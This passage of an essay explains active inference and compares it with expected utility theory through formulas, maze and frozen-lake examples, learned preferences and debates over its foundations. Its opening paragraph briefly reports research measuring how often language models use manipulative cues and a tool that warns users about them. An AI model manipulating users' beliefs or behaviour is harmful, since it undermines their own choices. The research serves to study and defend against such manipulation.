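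Because manipulative methods and changed minds don't always occur together, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative cues separately from whether people's beliefs or behaviour change. It covers nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. *AI Watchdog* (2026) proposes software that warns users about manipulative messages during a conversation. Its experiment records whether people notice a suspicious message separately from whether they comply with it. If people often notice such messages and comply anyway, disclosure alone won't protect their original preferences.

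## Active inference as a replacement for a fixed reward

The designer of Bob's assistant had to choose a utility function for it. Active inference, a theory of behaviour associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, replaces the reward function with a probability distribution over the observations each agent prefers. The agent acts to make its observations fit that distribution. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) argue in *Active inference* that what counts as rewarding then depends on the agent, not its environment, and can change over time.

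### Expected free energy

Active inference holds that living things maintain themselves by staying in unsurprising conditions. The surprise of an observation *o* is −log P(o), so less probable observations are more surprising. The theory also represents an agent's preferences as probabilities. The more the agent prefers an observation, the higher that observation's probability P(o | C) under the agent's preferred distribution, where C stands for its preferences.

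To compare plans, the agent predicts what it would observe under each and calculates the plan's expected free energy. For a plan π and one future step, this is

G(π) = −E[log P(o | C)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))]

Here *s* is the hidden state of the world, Q(s | π) is the agent's prediction of that state under the plan, and Q(s | o, π) is its updated belief after observing *o*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same. The first term is low when the plan leads to preferred observations. The second subtracts the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state. The agent favours plans with a low total.

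The same quantity can also be written as

G(π) = KL(Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C)) + E[H(o | s)]

Expected free energy is the mismatch between predicted and preferred observations plus the ambiguity, which is how uncertain the agent would be about its observations even if it knew the state.

The first term of the first formula is close to expected utility. Sajid and colleagues define preferences by giving each observation a utility U(o) and making P(o | C) proportional to e^U(o). The logarithm of P(o | C) is then U(o) minus a constant, so an agent that minimised this term alone would maximise expected utility. Any departure from expected utility theory must come from the information term.

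### A maze with a cue

Suppose an agent is at the junction of a T-shaped maze. One arm contains food and the other gives a shock, and each arm is equally likely to have the food. A nearby cue shows which arm has the food. The agent has two moves and can't leave an arm after entering it.

Suppose the agent's preferred distribution gives food a probability of 0.9, nothing 0.09 and a shock 0.01. Using natural logarithms, the surprise of these outcomes is 0.11, 2.41 and 4.61 respectively. If the food is equally likely to be in either of two places, finding out which one gives an information gain of ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

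| Plan | Expected surprise under its preferences | Information gained | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter an arm and stay there | 4.71 | 0.69 | 4.02 |
| Wait, then enter an arm | 4.76 | 0.69 | 4.07 |
| Visit the cue, then enter the arm it shows | 2.51 | 0.69 | 1.82 |

The agent should visit the cue. But all three plans provide the same information, so the information term doesn't affect the choice. An agent that considered only the outcomes would visit the cue as well, because it would then be sure of finding the food.

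In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) makes this point against an earlier comparison, in which an expected utility agent did badly in such a maze because it was supposedly indifferent between visiting the cue and staying put. If food is worth 1 and a shock −1, gambling on an arm is worth 0 on average, while visiting the cue first is worth 1. An expected utility agent therefore values information that improves its later choices, as the diner did when she tried the curry.

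The supposed indifference does arise if the agent can compare only fixed sequences of moves. "Cue, then left" finds the food half the time, and so does "wait, then left". The indifference comes from this limit on the agent's planning, not from its utility function. Rewarding such an agent for information can help it, much as internal rewards helped the limited agents that Singh, Sorg and their colleagues studied.

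Kuhn also considers a version in which the agent can leave the wrong arm and correct its mistake. The agent then earns a total of 2 if its first guess is right, 0 if it is wrong, and 1 if it visits the cue first. An agent with linear utility is indifferent between guessing and visiting the cue. If its utility is instead the square root of its total, guessing has an expected utility of 0.71 and visiting the cue has a utility of 1, so ordinary caution is enough to explain why it visits the cue.

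The information term makes a difference when the information is useless. Suppose the agent has one move left, can either wait or look at the cue, and will find no food either way. An active inference agent prefers looking at the cue by 0.69, while an agent that cares only about food is indifferent. We can still describe the active inference agent as maximising expected utility if we count what it learns as part of the outcome. This redescription passes Broome's test, because it is reasonable to want to know things for their own sake.

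### The frozen lake

Sajid and colleagues compared active inference with reinforcement learning on a 3 × 3 grid representing a frozen lake. A frisbee lay on one of two squares and a hole was on the other. The agent scored 100 if it reached the frisbee, and each episode ended when it reached either square or had made 15 moves. They ran every agent 200 times, for 500 episodes each time, first with the frisbee always in the same place. They then repeated the experiment, swapping the frisbee and the hole at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451.

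Two agents used Q-learning, which learns from experience how valuable each action is on each square. One moved at random 10% of the time, and the other started by moving at random and gradually stopped doing so. A third agent used Bayesian reinforcement learning, which tracks its uncertainty about the effects of its moves and the location of the reward. The researchers also tested an active inference agent with no preferences.

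| Agent | Average score, frisbee stays put | Average score, frisbee moves |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, decreasingly random | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The active inference agent recovered from each swap after one episode, while the reinforcement learners took about 40 episodes to recover from the first. The Bayesian learner took longer to recover with each swap because it had more old evidence to outweigh.

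The active inference agent did better when the world changed, but the researchers had told it about the two possible layouts. When it fell into the hole where the frisbee used to be, it could infer that the two had swapped places. The other agents had no such model and had to unlearn what they knew. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian learner with explicit beliefs about the layout might have done as well. The experiment therefore shows the advantage of a good model, but provides little evidence about whether minimising expected free energy is better than maximising reward.

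A second experiment supports this reading. With the frisbee in one place and rewards that matched the preferences, the Bayesian learner scored 99.8 and the active inference agent 99.5, and both needed about three moves. Even with no rewards or preferences, both kept exploring, and the Bayesian learner reached the frisbee in 40% of episodes and the active inference agent in 44%. The Q-learner went round in circles and never reached it.

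The swaps didn't change the active inference agent's preferences either. It preferred the frisbee to the hole by 8 units of log probability throughout, and only its beliefs about their locations changed. An agent with a fixed utility for frisbees could have behaved the same way.

### Learning what to prefer

Sajid and colleagues also let agents learn their own preferences. These agents started with no preference between outcomes and counted how often they experienced each one. The more often an outcome occurred, the more they preferred it. For example, suppose an agent starts with a count of 1 for each of three outcomes and then falls into the hole five times. The hole now has 6 of the 8 counts, so the agent gives it a preferred probability of 75%.

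Some agents fell into the hole early on and came to seek it out, while others came to prefer the frisbee. An agent learning about both the lake and its own preferences explored at first, but after five episodes it went straight to the hole.

This is a genuine change in preference, and it partly answers Van Gelder's complaint about where utilities come from. But the agent's success, judged by its new preferences, proves little, as with the factory manager who valued labour at 20 a unit. Repetition created the hole-seeking agent's preference, so the agent has nothing to be wrong about, whereas the diner who tried the curry could be wrong about whether she liked it.

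Sajid and colleagues count the agent that learned to seek holes as a success, because they think an active inference agent aims to behave consistently and persist over time. They accept that a designer who wanted the agent to fetch frisbees would disagree. A designer who let an assistant learn its goals this way would also risk making the effects of early accidents permanent, much as Bob's system could lock in whatever view he had at the start.

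Most active inference agents don't learn their preferences. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) observe in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that the preferred distribution, which replaces the fixed reward, usually stays fixed throughout a run as well.

### A preference for uncertain meals

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, note that we can read the logarithm of a preferred distribution as a reward function, and vice versa, but an active inference agent doesn't simply maximise that reward. When the agent can observe the state directly, there is no ambiguity, so its expected free energy is just the mismatch between its predictions and its preferences.

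Suppose we offer the agent from the maze a choice between a guaranteed meal and a lottery with a 90% chance of food, a 9% chance of nothing and a 1% chance of a shock. Its preferred distribution gives food a probability of only 0.9, so the guaranteed meal has a mismatch of ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11. The lottery matches the preferred distribution exactly, so its mismatch is zero, and the agent prefers it to the guaranteed meal. More generally, according to Sajid and colleagues, a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while an active inference agent tries to visit states in proportion to their preferred probabilities.

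Here active inference does conflict with expected utility theory. The agent prefers food to nothing and food to a shock, so by independence, replacing some of its chance of food with a chance of either should make the prospect worse. Yet the agent prefers such a lottery to a certain meal. If it doesn't look ahead, a dealer could charge it to swap the meal for the lottery and then, after a bad draw, charge it again to get the meal back.

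To restore consistency, we would have to count "food that was 90% likely" and "food that was certain" as different outcomes, and give the first a higher utility. Broome's rule forbids this unless the agent has a good reason to prefer food it might not have got. The courier's limit on her expected lateness raised the same problem. Matching proportions would make sense for someone who wanted varied meals over a week, but a utility function over whole histories can express that wish without making any single meal uncertain.

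### When it does maximise reward

The conflict disappears if the preferences are sharp enough. Da Costa and colleagues set the preferred probability of a state proportional to e^(βR), where R is its reward and β controls how strongly the agent favours rewarding states. Doubling β for the agent in the maze raises its preferred probability of food from 90% to 99%. As β grows without limit, the best states receive all the probability, and the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent chooses the one with the most varied future states, which leaves it more options.

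Even in this limit, the standard version of active inference is sure to choose the reward-maximising action only when it plans one step ahead. It scores fixed sequences of actions, then picks a first action by adding up the scores of all the sequences that begin with it. This can go wrong, for example, when an agent chooses between two doors. The first leads at random to one of two rooms, which the agent can tell apart, with food on the left in one and on the right in the other. Behind the second door, the agent has a 60% chance of food whichever way it turns.

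It should take the first door, look at the room and then choose which way to turn, which guarantees the food. But the fixed plans "first door, then left" and "first door, then right" each find food only half the time, so the standard version takes the second door.

A recursive version called sophisticated inference avoids the mistake by reasoning backwards from the last step, as the sophisticated addict did. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the same limit this version maximises expected reward over any finite number of steps. They assume that the agent knows the rewards and the effects of its actions, and infers any hidden states exactly.

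Some proponents conclude that expected utility theory is a special case of active inference, which Kuhn calls the subsumption thesis. Kuhn objects that the comparison usually treats rewards as utilities, whereas economists since Bernoulli have allowed utility to be a curved function of reward. In one of Kuhn's examples, a paraglider can climb a 1 km mountain, with a 60% chance of reaching the top, or a 1.5 km mountain, with a 40% chance. If she fails, she ends up in a chasm at height 0. If her preferences depend directly on height, the two climbs have the same expected free energy, because both have an average height of 0.6 km and are equally uncertain, but a cautious expected utility maximiser picks the safer mountain.

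An active inference agent could pick it too if the agent's preferred distribution were based on a curved function of height. Kuhn doubts that a utility function specific to the agent fits the theory's physical outlook. But Sajid and colleagues insist that what is rewarding depends on the creature, which seems to allow such a function.

### Expected utility with a price on thinking

Kuhn also tries to derive active inference from expected utility theory through information-theoretic bounded rationality. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) develops this approach for agents that can't examine every option. A perfect maximiser has to check every plan. The bounded agent draws plans at random, favouring those it already expects to be good, and stops when it finds one that is good enough. The effort depends on how demanding the agent is, not directly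 on the number of plans.

In the form that Kuhn uses, the agent starts with a distribution P and moves to a distribution Q that maximises

E_Q[U] − (1/β) · KL(Q ‖ P)

The first term is expected utility, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the agent's initial choice probabilities, P. The parameter β is higher when deliberation takes fewer resources. The optimal choice probabilities, Q, are proportional to P · e^(βU), where U is the utility of each option. Suppose an agent has two options, worth 1 and 0, and starts out equally likely to choose either. With β = 0 it doesn't deliberate and picks the better one half the time. With β = 1 it picks the better one 73% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99%.

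Kuhn applies the same penalty to an agent's predictions about the state each action will lead to, and treats the solution as the agent's preferred distribution over states. When the agent can observe the state, it minimises the mismatch between its predicted and preferred states, as an active inference agent does.

This derivation relies on Kuhn's substantial assumption that the preferred distribution is the same for every action. The solution actually depends on the action, because each action has its own starting distribution P. Without the assumption, the two agents can behave differently. If the paraglider's utility is height and β is 1, the highest value of the formula is 0.71 for the first mountain and 0.87 for the second, so an agent that maximises it chooses the second. The active inference agent is indifferent between them.

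When the state is hidden, Kuhn finds that the bounded agent and the active inference agent differ even with the assumption. The bounded agent's objective is expected free energy minus the ambiguity term, so it measures how well observations match the agent's preferences but not how clearly they reveal the state. Suppose two food dispensers each deliver food half the time. The first delivers exactly when it is full, so the result shows whether it is full, while the second delivers at random. The bounded agent is indifferent between them, but the active inference agent prefers the first by 0.69.

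An agent that must work to make a meal certain may sensibly settle for a 90% chance of getting it. But the effort of thinking does not justify preferring an uncertain meal to a certain one that takes no extra effort.

### The dispute over its foundations

Proponents of active inference defend it with an argument from physics, whereas defenders of expected utility theory can appeal to axioms and money pumps. The argument is that anything that maintains itself over time will behave as if it were minimising free energy. Champion and colleagues question whether this justifies the formula that active inference agents actually use.

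Champion and colleagues distinguish four versions of expected free energy in the literature. One compares predicted and preferred observations and then adds ambiguity, as in the second formula above. All four versions can be recovered from it, two of them only as upper bounds, but they knew of no argument from first principles for adopting it. Another version, which compares states instead of observations, has such an argument, but only one of the other three versions follows from that version.

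The version based on observations can also conflict with the agent's model of the world. Suppose there are two states and two observations, and each state produces its own observation 60% of the time and the other observation 40% of the time. An agent might prefer to see the first observation 80% of the time, but even if the world were always in the first state, the agent would see it only 60% of the time. To reach 80%, the two states would need probabilities of 2 and −1. The designer therefore has to choose preferences that the model allows, or give up the mathematical connection between the four versions.

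Even a better derivation from physics would not make active inference a standard of rational choice. The derivation would show how persisting things behave, but an agent can persist while choosing badly, as a starling does when it waits longer than it needs to for the same food.
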